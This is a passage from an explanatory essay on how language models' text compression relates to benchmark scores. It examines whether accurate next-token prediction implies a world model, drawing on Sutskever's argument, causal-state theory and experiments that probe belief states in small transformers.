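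The method does not work for every open model either, and Yuan and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi-4 and some versions of Qwen3 because their developers had not released the base models. There is no public evidence on whether the 2024 correlation still holds for the leading models. It could well be weaker, since much of their recent improvement comes from training after pretraining. Seed-OSS gives a small hint of this, because adding synthetic instruction data to its pretraining improved its scores on some tests but left its information capacity almost unchanged.

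### Possible explanations

If models that compress better also score higher on tests, better compression may produce the ability, model size and training data may produce both, or test scores may depend on the same text statistics that a compressor uses.

Size alone cannot explain the correlation. Huang and colleagues tested ten models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on programming, and the correlation among these, calculated from the published figures, is −0.96. For knowledge, the correlation is −0.81 among the seven models of that size. It is only −0.31 among the six largest, but their scores are all within 2.2 points of each other, and rewording a prompt can change a score by about that much.

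Differences in training data are harder to rule out as an explanation. Several of the ten programming models were trained mainly on code, which would help them both compress code and write it. Du and colleagues removed this difference by training all their models on the same text. Models with the same loss had the same scores on all 12 tests, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less. With the data fixed, loss predicted test scores better than size did.

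Models that compress better do not always perform better on tests. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) used artificial text, some of it generated by simple grammars, and found that larger models gave more useful internal representations than smaller ones with the same loss, with an advantage of 2.0% to 6.9%. Du and colleagues reply that related theory applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, which large language models are not. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), pretraining loss did not predict the results on some tasks.

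Some of the correlation between compression and test scores comes from how researchers score the tests. In 4 of the 12 tests in the 2024 study, the model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability after adjusting for length, which is the option it compresses best for its length. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports HellaSwag results in bits per byte because accuracy varies so much from one checkpoint to the next. In the other eight tests, however, the model had to write an answer, and the correlation was no weaker. For TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it was −0.951. Even these tests overlap with compression in a looser sense, since a fact that helps a model answer a trivia question also helps it predict web pages that mention the fact.

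#### Interventions on the training data

The strongest evidence of a causal link comes from changing what models train on. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, ranked six Llama models by test score. For each of 900,000 web pages, they counted in how many of the 15 pairs of models the one with the higher test score also compressed the page better. They then trained a small classifier to find more pages with a high count. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of these pages beat one trained on 300 billion unselected tokens.

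Learning to compress the right text thus raises scores, but the experiment changes the data as well as the compression, so it cannot separate their effects. The method is also sensitive to the choice of models. When Shum and colleagues used models from several families, the selected pages were no better than random ones. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) used 90 models for a similar purpose and found large gains from unfiltered web text but none from text that had already been heavily filtered. Its predictions of test rankings were also inaccurate for models with unusual training data, such as Microsoft's Phi. This agrees with *LLMs on the Line* (2025), which concludes that the training data determines how the loss on one kind of text relates to the loss on another.

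#### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would train many models from scratch, with different sizes, amounts of training and mixtures of sources, so that they all compress the same new text to the same number of bits per character. If only compression of that text affects test scores, the models should all score the same. Du and colleagues did this for size and amount of training but kept the mixture of sources fixed.

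Running the same models on rewritten versions of the tests, which require the same reasoning but use invented names, new numbers and unfamiliar rules, would help show how much the scores depend on text statistics. If the correlation between compression and scores held on the original tests but mostly disappeared on the rewritten ones, shared text statistics would be the better explanation.

### What the correlation implies about a single model

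The correlation describes a group of models, but it also predicts the test score of another base model of the same kind, usually to within a few points. It does not show how the model gets its answers. Mistral 7B and Llama 1 65B could reach the same code length and the same score with quite different internal methods, and we can't tell from either number whether a model has learned a world model or a very large collection of patterns.

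An average over all characters can also hide whether a model has a particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation, and a model that can do the calculation saves 10 bits on each of those tokens. This saves an average of 0.001 bits per token, or about 0.00025 bits per character. When Huang and colleagues drew new samples of web text, their measurements for the same model varied by about 0.002 bits per character, eight times as much. Two models could therefore appear to compress equally well when only one of them can do arithmetic.

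## The argument that good compression requires a model of the world

Some researchers have argued that a program can predict text extremely well only if it models the things the text is about. Two models with equal code lengths may work quite differently inside, but on this view the room for such differences disappears as compression improves.

The term "world model" has at least three meanings. Suppose a program has to continue the log of a lift in a seven-storey building. The log lists moves, such as "up 2" or "down 1", and sometimes gives the floor the lift has reached.

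- An output match means that the program's probabilities agree with the lift's behaviour. After moves that lead to floor 5, it expects "floor 5" and gives "up 3" almost no probability.
- State tracking means that something inside the program, such as a stored number, stands for the current floor and changes with each move.
- A transferable model means that the program represents the floors, and the rules for moving between them, in a form it can use for new tasks. It could plan a trip from floor 2 to floor 6 while floor 4 is closed, although the log contains no plans.

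A program could match the output using an enormous table that lists the right continuation for every sequence of moves, with no part of it representing the floor. Another program could store the floor number and still be unable to plan a trip.

### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows:

1. Text carries traces of the world that produced it.
2. The shortest code for text must exploit every regularity in it, including those that come from the world.
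3. Training brings a language model's code length close to that of the shortest code.
4. The trained model therefore represents the world.

The early versions had a more modest conclusion, which concerned only output. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, considers a machine that can compute the probability P(s) that people would write any string s. For a question q, it can then compute the probability of each possible answer a:

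P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

If the machine draws its answers from these probabilities, its answers have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge in Turing's imitation game cannot tell the two apart. An earlier abstract by Mahoney, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that perfect compression is harder than winning the game. The judge has an imperfect idea of how people answer, and the machine wins if its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than a real person's. A machine can win by always giving the most typical answer and still be a poor compressor.

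Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that the best compressors of the time reached about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people about 1. They added that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general artificial intelligence. Language models have since compressed English to well below 1.5 bits per character, and the chatbots built on them converse fluently about almost any subject, so the link between compressing text and imitating its writers has held up well.

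Hutter goes further and links compression to understanding. The Hutter Prize's FAQ shows a Wikipedia passage about the web formats HTML and XML with twelve words missing. Someone who knows no English could guess two of them, because "HTML and XML" appears before "documents" earlier in the passage. A reader of English can also supply "two" in the phrase "of which there are … types" by counting the types that follow. Only someone who knows the subject is likely to fill in "attribute values". The more a reader understands, the more words an editor can delete without losing information.

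### Sutskever's version

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the argument its best-known form in 2023. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. In a conversation that month with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023), he argued that text is "a projection of the world" because people's circumstances, motives and feelings shape what they write. He said a network has to learn about these causes to predict the writing accurately, and that more accurate prediction requires a more detailed picture of them.

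Sutskever's example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers all the characters and names the murderer. Predicting that name well from the preceding text seems to require solving the case.

His other argument explains why learning to predict one body of text should help with a different task. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports the talk, which he gave at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Take two files, X and Y, and compress them as one. A good compressor will use patterns from X to shorten Y, so it saves

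c(X) + c(Y) − c(XY)

where c is the compressed length. Suppose an English encyclopedia and a French one take 20 megabytes each when compressed separately, but 32 megabytes together. The two share 8 megabytes of structure. The languages have different words, so much of the saving has to come from shared content. A compressor that has met the length of the Loire in English needs very few bits for the same figure in French.

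*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post about the talk, gives the formula for an ideal compressor. With K for Kolmogorov complexity,

K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y | X) + a small logarithmic term

K(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can also read X. If X is a huge collection of text and Y is a set of exam answers, an ideal compressor run on both files together uses everything in X that can help compress Y. Sutskever thinks that large networks trained by gradient descent approximate this compressor, and that larger ones come closer.

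The formula gives the number of shared bits but not their source. Two English novels share spelling and grammar, and the formula would give the same saving of 8 megabytes whether it came from facts or from word endings. According to the blog post, the theory also does not account for how long programs take to run or assume that they contain internal representations. The argument about two files is therefore stronger as an explanation of why pretraining helps with later tasks than as support for the claim that the network contains a model of the world.

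### Text as a record of the world

Text carries traces of the world, and Hutter points out that even typing errors do. Some keyboard layouts swap y and z, so a compressor could save bits by detecting which articles contain the resulting errors. The harder questions are how much a learner can recover from such traces and what exactly they are traces of.

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known reason for doubt. In their thought experiment, a very clever octopus listens to the messages between two people and learns the patterns so well that it can pose as one of them. Then the other person asks how to use some sticks to fight off a bear. The octopus has never connected any word to a thing, so it cannot give useful advice.

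Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that the octopus has read too little. If it had followed all the web's traffic for 20 years, it might well suggest something sensible about sticks and bears. They also object to treating understanding as a single ability. When someone with a heavy load calls out "door!", understanding could mean knowing how to use the word in a sentence, recognising a door, grasping that the person wants help, or opening the door. A model trained only on text cannot open doors, but Sahlgren and Carlsson see no reason in principle why it could not master language as well as a person.

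Hutter similarly argues that text can teach spatial knowledge. Novels describe houses to the right of trees, and enough such descriptions would let a learner build a map without seeing a picture. He cites Helen Keller, the deafblind author, as evidence that language alone can teach people anything a written test can examine. Her case is weaker evidence than this suggests, because she could touch and smell, and she learned her first words by connecting them with what she felt.

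Mahoney points out that a blind person can know that the sky is blue from being told. In 2009 he still considered it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from raw text alone, but later models clearly could. Reading may not teach someone how to swim or what a new smell is like, but Mahoney doubts that any written test could detect the lack of such knowledge.

#### The world and descriptions of it

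A compressor of text has to predict what people write, which sometimes differs from what is true. Medieval astronomers calculated tables of planetary positions from Ptolemy's theory, in which the planets move on circles whose centres move on other circles. The shortest code for those tables is a program that carries out Ptolemy's method, because that method produced the numbers. A program that used Kepler's ellipses would predict the planets' actual positions more accurately, but it would be worse at predicting the numbers in the tables.

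How often ordinary prose mentions something can differ from how common it is. Most sheep are white, so writers rarely mention their color, while "black sheep" is a common phrase. An accurate compressor must reproduce this habit, so its probabilities for the word before "sheep" are a misleading guide to the color of real sheep.

A large collection of text also contains modern planetary tables, books on why Ptolemy was wrong and statistics on sheep farming. An ideal compressor would need Ptolemy's method for the old tables, modern astronomy for the new ones and a way to tell which it was reading. So the premise holds in a modified form. Text contains information about what its writers believed and, through their observations, about the world, though more about some subjects than others.

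### How many bits an inference is worth

The second premise is nearly true by definition. If a code doesn't use a regularity that would save more bits than it takes to describe, a shorter code exists. The shortest code therefore uses every such regularity.

Finding that code can be hard, however. Mahoney gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". A very short program can reproduce the file, but the file looks random to anyone without the key, just as a pseudorandom string does to a predictor without its seed. This is unlikely to matter much for ordinary prose, since human readers can already predict it well.

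A more serious difficulty is that some kinds of understanding improve compression very little. Suppose the detective novel has eight suspects. A reader with no idea who did it gives each a probability of 1/8, so encoding the name takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A reader who has solved the case gives the right name a probability close to 1, so encoding it takes almost none. Solving the case therefore saves only about 3 bits.

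A novel of 500,000 characters takes about 500,000 bits at 1 bit per character, which is Mahoney's estimate of the entropy of English without capitals and punctuation. The solution saves

3 / 500,000 = 0.000006 bits per character, or 0.0006% of the code

That is less than 1/300 of how much Huang and colleagues' measurements of a single model varied between samples of web text, so the ability to solve the crimes barely changes a model's average loss.

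Solving the case may save fewer than 3 bits. Someone who knows the genre may already suspect the helpful friend whom nobody has questioned. If that suspicion gives the true murderer a probability of 1/2, the name takes 1 bit, and the clues can save only that bit. A careless model that always gives the butler 99%, and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other seven suspects, needs about 9.5 bits whenever the butler is innocent. The safest policy for a model that can't solve the case is to spread its probability evenly over the suspects, which limits its loss to 3 bits.

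Sutskever's supporters have two good replies. The first is that knowing the murderer's identity helps predict more than a single word. The confession, the motive and the explanation of each clue also become easier to predict, and a reader who suspects the right person early will be less surprised by many later events. However, any model can get much of this benefit once the name has appeared in the text.

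The other reply is that the ability to weigh evidence is useful in many texts, including court reports, medical case notes and accounts of repairs. Suppose it saves 3 bits for every 500,000 characters in a training set of 10 trillion characters, or 60 million bits (7.5 megabytes) in total. Even a code that counted the size of the model would gain from including the ability if it took up less space than that. Training also adjusts the weights after individual mistakes, and a 3-bit error on one name is about as large as the error on a typical token. So a model can learn to make such inferences even if they account for a small share of the average loss, but a low average loss is poor evidence that it has learned them.

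#### Exact and near-optimal compression

A nearly optimal compressor can therefore miss far more inferences than an optimal one. A compressor that reached the entropy of novels exactly would have to make the best possible use of the clues in every detective story. One that used 0.1% more bits than the entropy would use 500 extra bits per novel, which is enough to miss more than 160 inferences worth 3 bits each, so it could fail to solve any of the cases it read.

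A simple rule can often predict nearly as well as a deep theory. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years without knowing that the Moon moves between the Earth and the Sun. Encoding a list of eclipse dates with their rule would take only a few more bits than encoding it with a theory of orbits, and those extra bits would be the only sign that the code did not use the theory. Claims about what the shortest code must contain therefore do not automatically apply to a model that compresses very well.

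### How close training comes to the shortest code

Training moves models toward better compression, as the argument requires, because lowering the pretraining loss shortens the compressed text. Losses have fallen steadily with larger models and more data, which fits Sutskever's picture, but the entropy of language is unknown, so nobody can tell how much further losses can fall.

Pretraining also departs from the theory because its loss does not count the size of the weights, so a network can lower its loss on the training text by memorising passages. Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, since loss has also fallen greatly on new text, where memorised passages do not help. Still, the link to Kolmogorov complexity is looser than Sutskever's talk suggests.

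Haddadi and Teahan's letter-substitution test is relevant to the idea that a good compressor finds what two files share. Their small Llama model had learned from a vast amount of ordinary English, yet it failed to find the simple connection between that English and the scrambled text. Larger models may find it, but the case shows that a model can compress familiar text well and still fail to use a regularity that a person would notice.

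In November 2025, Sutskever told the same podcast that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). This is hard to reconcile with the view that training brings models close to the ideal compressor, which would learn as much from its data as any learner could.

### From accurate predictions to a model of the world

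If training did reach the shortest code, the model's probabilities would match those of the source. That match would not establish that the model tracks state or has learned a transferable model, because those are claims about what happens inside the program, and many programs can produce the same output.

Compression rules out a model that simply looks up its answers in a complete table. Legg and Hutter recount an objection to the Turing test by the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle, who argued that a machine could pass it using such a table. The computer scientist David Dowe suggested also requiring the machine to hold its knowledge in compressed form. Even for messages of only 100 characters, with 26 letters and a space, a complete table would need about 10¹⁴³ entries. A language model is far smaller, so it must use some structure in the text.

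Compact programs can still differ in how they compute the same result. To add up the numbers from 1 to n, a program can add them one at a time, keeping a running total, or it can calculate n(n + 1)/2. Both give the same answer for every n, but only the first keeps a running total. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* makes the same point about networks. A transformer with a hundred layers and all its weights set to zero behaves exactly like a one-line program that always outputs zero. Two programs that assign the same probabilities to the data give it the same code length, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

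#### Two causal stories with the same code length

Imagine a file of medical records that gives two facts about each patient, whether they sleep badly and whether their mood is low. In one possible world, poor sleep causes low mood. In another, low mood causes poor sleep. A program based on either story can generate the file:

- In the sleep-first program, 40% of patients sleep badly. Low mood follows in 75% of those who do and in one third of those who don't.
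- In the mood-first program, 50% of patients have a low mood. Poor sleep follows in 60% of those who do and in 20% of those who don't.

| Patient's record | Sleep-first program | Mood-first program | Probability | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep and low mood | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.74 bits |
| Poor sleep only | 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.32 bits |
| Low mood only | 0.6 × 1/3 | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.32 bits |
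| Neither | 0.6 × 2/3 | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.32 bits |

Both programs assign the same probability to any given record, so they compress any file of records to the same length, about 1.85 bits per patient. Each program needs three numbers, so counting model size would not distinguish them either. If the file always lists sleep before mood, a next-token predictor will estimate the chance of poor sleep first in both worlds, because it predicts the text in order.

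The two stories differ in what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a new treatment cures poor sleep completely. In the story where sleep affects mood, the share of patients with a low mood falls from 50% to 33%. In the other story, it stays at 50%. A doctor needs to know which story is right, but compressing the original records can't determine that, however good the compression is.

Language models are trained on reports of clinical trials and sentences that state causes outright, as well as tables of records. If sleep does affect mood and the file includes patients who received the treatment, the sleep-first program needs 0.918 bits to encode each treated patient's mood, while the mood-first program needs 1. The sleep-first program therefore saves about 82 bits over 1,000 treated patients. Text can show which variable affects the other, but only where somebody tested it or wrote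 about it, and the saving may again be very small.

#### What a proof needs to assume

Some mathematical results do get from accurate prediction to a model's internals, and they need extra assumptions to do it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, study a setting in which hidden concepts, such as the topic or the mood of a passage, generate both the context x and the next token. Let f(x) be the list of numbers that the model computes from the context just before its final layer. They prove that, approximately,

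f(x) = A [log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + b

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the possible combinations of concept values, and A and b are a fixed matrix and a fixed list of numbers. The model's internal numbers are thus a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each combination. This is a form of state tracking. The proof relies mainly on these assumptions:

- The model's next-token probabilities are exactly right.
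- The context affects the next token only through the concepts.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- The final layer distinguishes between enough different tokens.

The assumption of exact prediction never holds for a real model, and the proof does not cover a small excess loss. The matrix A can also merge many combinations of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a model may have only a few thousand internal numbers for each token, which is in general too few to recover every combination's probability. Liu and colleagues allow the concepts to cause one another in any arrangement, and the formula does not identify the true one, so the theorem would leave the question about sleep and mood open even if all its assumptions held.

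### A blurry copy of the web

The writer Ted Chiang interpreted the link between language models and compression differently. In a February 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and the computer fills the gaps with something plausible. Similarly, a chatbot keeps an approximation of what it has read and produces fluent text that may be wrong in its details.

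A chatbot resembles a lossy compressor because it has only its weights to work with. Hutter notes that any lossy compressor becomes lossless if one adds a list of its errors, which a chatbot lacks. A language model joined to an arithmetic coder loses nothing, because the compressed file contains the information that the model's predictions lack.

A lossy copy of the web can still contain a great deal of knowledge, depending on what it loses. Mahoney calculates that if there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence with the same meaning, discarding the author's choice among them saves only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A sentence of 100 characters takes about 100 bits, so about 90 would remain for its content. Chiang worries that a model could instead keep the typical wording of a subject and lose the facts. Both would be lossy copies, so calling a chatbot a lossy copy does not show whether it has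 lost wording or facts.

### Understanding as competence through predictive compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, stated the strongest view, that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, defend a weaker connection between the two. They start with Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's catalogue by copying it in shorthand, but the shorthand, unlike Kepler's laws, couldn't be used to work out where Venus will be on later days.

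Their account begins with why people care about understanding. We need to know whom to trust and learn from, but we usually see only a small part of what a person can do. So we look for signs of understanding, such as a clear explanation or a good answer to an unusual question, as evidence that the person will also succeed in unfamiliar situations.

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as having a mental model that preserves how the parts of a subject depend on one another and so makes the subject easier to predict and compress. A mechanic who knows that a faulty thermostat can stop the coolant from circulating is less surprised when an engine overheats. Good understanding leads to short descriptions because anything a model can predict doesn't have to be stored separately. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding, meaning that it follows from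 understanding but isn't the same thing.

The reverse inference, from good compression to a model of the world, is much weaker. Queloz and Beckmann grant that a zip program responds to real structure in the form of repeated strings and common symbols, but that structure is in the file and unrelated to its subject. Similarly, the stenographer found regularities in Brahe's notation, whereas Kepler found them in the planets. A language model's short code could come from regularities in word sequences, English grammar or the things people write about. All three are deeper than the regularities a zip program uses, but only capturing the last would count as modeling the world.

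Their account also explains why a world model inside a network might look nothing like Kepler's laws. They describe learning as the search for a model M that minimises

L(D | M) + λ L(M)

where L(M) is the length of the model, L(D | M) is the length of future data under that model, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. With λ = 1, this has the form of the two-part code from the minimum description length principle. People have to remember their models, show others that they understand and teach what they know, so human understanding tends towards a few short principles. Pretraining puts no direct price on the length of the weights, which amounts to a λ near zero for a network of fixed size.

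Queloz and Beckmann expect such training to produce "opaque understanding", in which a model predicts well but is too large and tangled for anyone to state or teach. If they are right, the absence of neat laws inside a network would be weak evidence that it has no world model. They suggest looking instead at how a system handles hard new cases and questions about hypothetical changes in conditions, and at whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

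## What optimal prediction requires a model to keep track of

A program whose predictions are exactly right must distinguish between any two pasts that give different probabilities for what comes next. Physicists worked out the mathematics of this in a theory called computational mechanics, long before large language models existed.

### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, sort the possible histories of a source, meaning everything it might have emitted so far, into groups. Two histories h and h′ belong together if they give the same probability to every possible continuation:

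P(future | h) = P(future | h′), for every future of every length

They call these groups causal states. For example, a source might repeat a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1, and the result of a fair coin flip, written as 0 or 1. Its output might include 011010011. Once a history is long enough to reveal the position in the cycle, the rest of it, including the results of earlier flips, doesn't help predict what comes next. The source therefore has three causal states, one for each kind of next symbol: a 0, a 1 or a flip.

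Half of all the symbols are 0s and half are 1s, so a code based on frequencies alone needs 1 bit per symbol. Looking further back shortens the code:

| What the predictor uses | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Symbol frequencies | 1 |
| The last symbol | 0.918 |
| The last two symbols | 0.667 |
| The last three symbols, or the position in the cycle | 0.333 |

If a source repeats a 0, a 1 and a fair coin flip, someone who knows the position in the cycle needs no bits for the 0 and the 1 and one bit for the flip, an average of 1/3 of a bit per symbol. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) explains that the entropy per symbol of any such source is the average uncertainty about the next symbol in each causal state, weighted by how often the source is in that state.

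### How a belief settles

An observer who starts reading in the middle of the file doesn't know the position. The best they can do is hold a belief state, which assigns a probability to each position. When a symbol arrives, they multiply each position's probability by the chance that the position would have produced that symbol, shift each probability to the next position, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

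Suppose the observer reads 1, 0, 1, 1:

| Symbols so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is a flip | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer is certain of the position after at most three symbols and stays certain. Finding the position adds log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits on average, once per file. A file of 3,000 symbols takes about 1,002 bits.

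### Why an exact predictor needs the causal states

In the table, the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/2 after both 10 and 101. Suppose a program reads one symbol at a time, keeps only a summary of the past, and stores the same summary for these two histories because their predictions agree. If a 1 arrives, 10 becomes 101, after which the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/2, and 101 becomes 1011, after which the next symbol is certainly 0. The program had the same summary and read the same new symbol in both cases, so it makes the same prediction, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

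Shalizi and Crutchfield prove the general version for sources whose statistics do not change over time. If a summary predicts the future as well as the full history does, then any two histories with the same summary also have the same causal state, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero. The proof relies on the fact that the entropy of a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its parts unless the parts are identical. A summary that groups histories with different distributions over futures predicts a mixture of those distributions, so encoding the future always takes more bits on average.

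A perfect summary must keep at least the information in the causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield also show that the causal states take the least memory of any perfect summary, about 1.6 bits for the coin source. Any other perfect summary that takes equally little memory groups pasts in the same way, under different labels.

Pretraining scores a language model only on the next token, but under one condition that is enough to make it keep information about the distant future. Shalizi and Shalizi give the condition in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*. If a summary of the past is sufficient for predicting the next symbol, and a program can update it from its old value and the new symbol alone, then it is sufficient for predicting the whole future. In the coin example, the program that did not distinguish 10 from 101 predicted the next symbol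 just as well, but its prediction of the symbol after that was worse.

This argument fits recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. A transformer can look back at every token in its window, so it could drop a distinction at one position and work it out again at the next. The proof therefore shows only that a transformer must have worked out a distinction by the time that distinction affects the next token, not where or in what form it holds the information.

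### Looking for belief states in a small transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested what training produces in practice, using a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The main source has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. Each state has a most likely letter, which it emits 85% of the time, and it emits each of the other two 7.5% of the time.

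Unlike the coin source, this one never lets an observer become certain of the hidden state. After one A, the ideal observer gives the A-favouring state a probability of 85%. After AA, this rises to about 97%, but if a B follows, it drops to 54%, with 42% for the B-favouring state. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern with structure at ever smaller scales. The source has only three hidden states, but an exact predictor must distinguish infinitely many beliefs about them.

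Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of ten letters. The letters were its only input, and its only objective was to predict the next one. At each position, the final layer produces 64 numbers, called activations. The team calculated the correct belief for every input, then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the activations that best matched the belief's three probabilities. These weighted sums closely reproduced the fractal.

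With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might find a pattern that means nothing, so the team ran several checks:

- They repeated the analysis at several points in training, and the fractal emerged gradually.
- They fitted the regression on 20% of the data, and it still worked on the other 80%.
- They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and the read-outs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

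In the three-letter source, each belief gives different next-letter probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show much the same pattern as one that represented the beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which emits two coin flips and then a 1 if the flips differ or a 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol.

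The team measured the distances between the network's representations of different histories. Distances between the correct beliefs for those histories accounted for 95% of the variation, while distances between the next-symbol probabilities accounted for only 31%. The network therefore held information about the future beyond the next symbol. A regression could recover the beliefs only from the activations of all layers together. The final layer only has to produce the next prediction, so it can discard distinctions that do not affect that prediction.

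#### Whether the network uses what the read-out finds

A regression can find information that the network never uses. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their network used the information they found, but Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did, on the same network, in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They changed the activations by the amount that should move the belief to a chosen target, then compared the network's new predictions with those of an ideal observer who held that belief.

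| How they chose which combinations of activations to change | Error when reading the belief | Error in predictions after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for combinations that change predictions correctly | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the beliefs most accurately, but changing the combinations of activations it found barely affected the network's predictions. This is because regression weights each independent direction in the activations by its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5 gets only 0.2. The regression therefore relies heavily on directions in which the activations hardly vary, even if the network ignores them.

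Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the two weights become about 0.01 and 0.2. The directions found by ridge regression gave a less exact reading of the belief, but changing them made the network predict almost as if it had read a different history. Together, the two methods support the claim that the small transformer has internal numbers that correspond to the belief and that its predictions depend on them, which is a stronger claim than the 2024 experiment could support.

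Emneby and colleagues saw the same pattern when they looked for people's birth years in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Changing the direction that ordinary regression found had no more effect than leaving the model alone, while changing the one that ridge regression found roughly halved the error.

### Belief states in other networks

An ideal observer updates its previous belief with each new symbol. A transformer's attention step instead adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a one-layer transformer represents beliefs under this constraint. Each earlier letter pushes the representation towards one corner of the triangle, and the push weakens with distance. For a version of the three-letter source that changes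 state more often, each step back reduces the push to 55% of its previous size.

Adding up the letters' separate contributions ignores how the letters affect one another, so the result is a different fractal from the ideal one. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted this different fractal's shape from the equations. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transforms it into the correct belief geometry. The network reaches nearly the right beliefs without following the observer's step-by-step procedure.

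The hidden states a model tracks need not correspond to the parts of any mechanism. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on sources that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. A few numbers can still summarise the past of such a source perfectly if they follow the mathematics of a quantum bit instead of ordinary probability. Both kinds of network learned this description, although neither the training data nor the computers were quantum. Networks with random weights did not have it, so training must have produced it.

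Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied a source made of several parts. They ran five small sources and combined their outputs at each step into one token from a vocabulary of 432, so that nothing in the data showed there were five parts. Each source has a state with three components, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Tracking the combinations takes 242 numbers, while tracking each source separately takes 5 × 2 = 10.

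The activations settled into about 10 dimensions, even in networks with room for all 242. This revises the 2024 paper's suggestion that a perfect predictor would need as many internal dimensions as the smallest generating model has states. When the team linked the five sources, so that treating them as separate made predictions somewhat less accurate, the networks still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later.

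The evidence is thin for ordinary language. Nobody knows the hidden states of English, so there are no correct beliefs to compare with a model's activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for groups of internal features whose joint activity formed a triangle or a similar shape. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. None of the three randomly assembled control groups passed this test.

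Only one of the five groups also stood out when Levinson altered the activations and checked whether the text changed as expected. It seems to separate writing about other people from writing in the first person and writing that addresses the reader. But it scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best control group, and the evaluator could not reliably recognise the kind of text at one of the group's three corners. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

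### What is proved and what is found

The theorem shows that a perfect predictor must have the information in the causal states when it needs it. The trained networks in the experiments also held this information in a simple linear form, which exact prediction doesn't require. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-flip task perfectly without laying out its belief states linearly. The linear layout seems to result from how ordinary training finds its solutions, and a large model trained on natural text is not guaranteed to share it.

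### From the next token to whole texts

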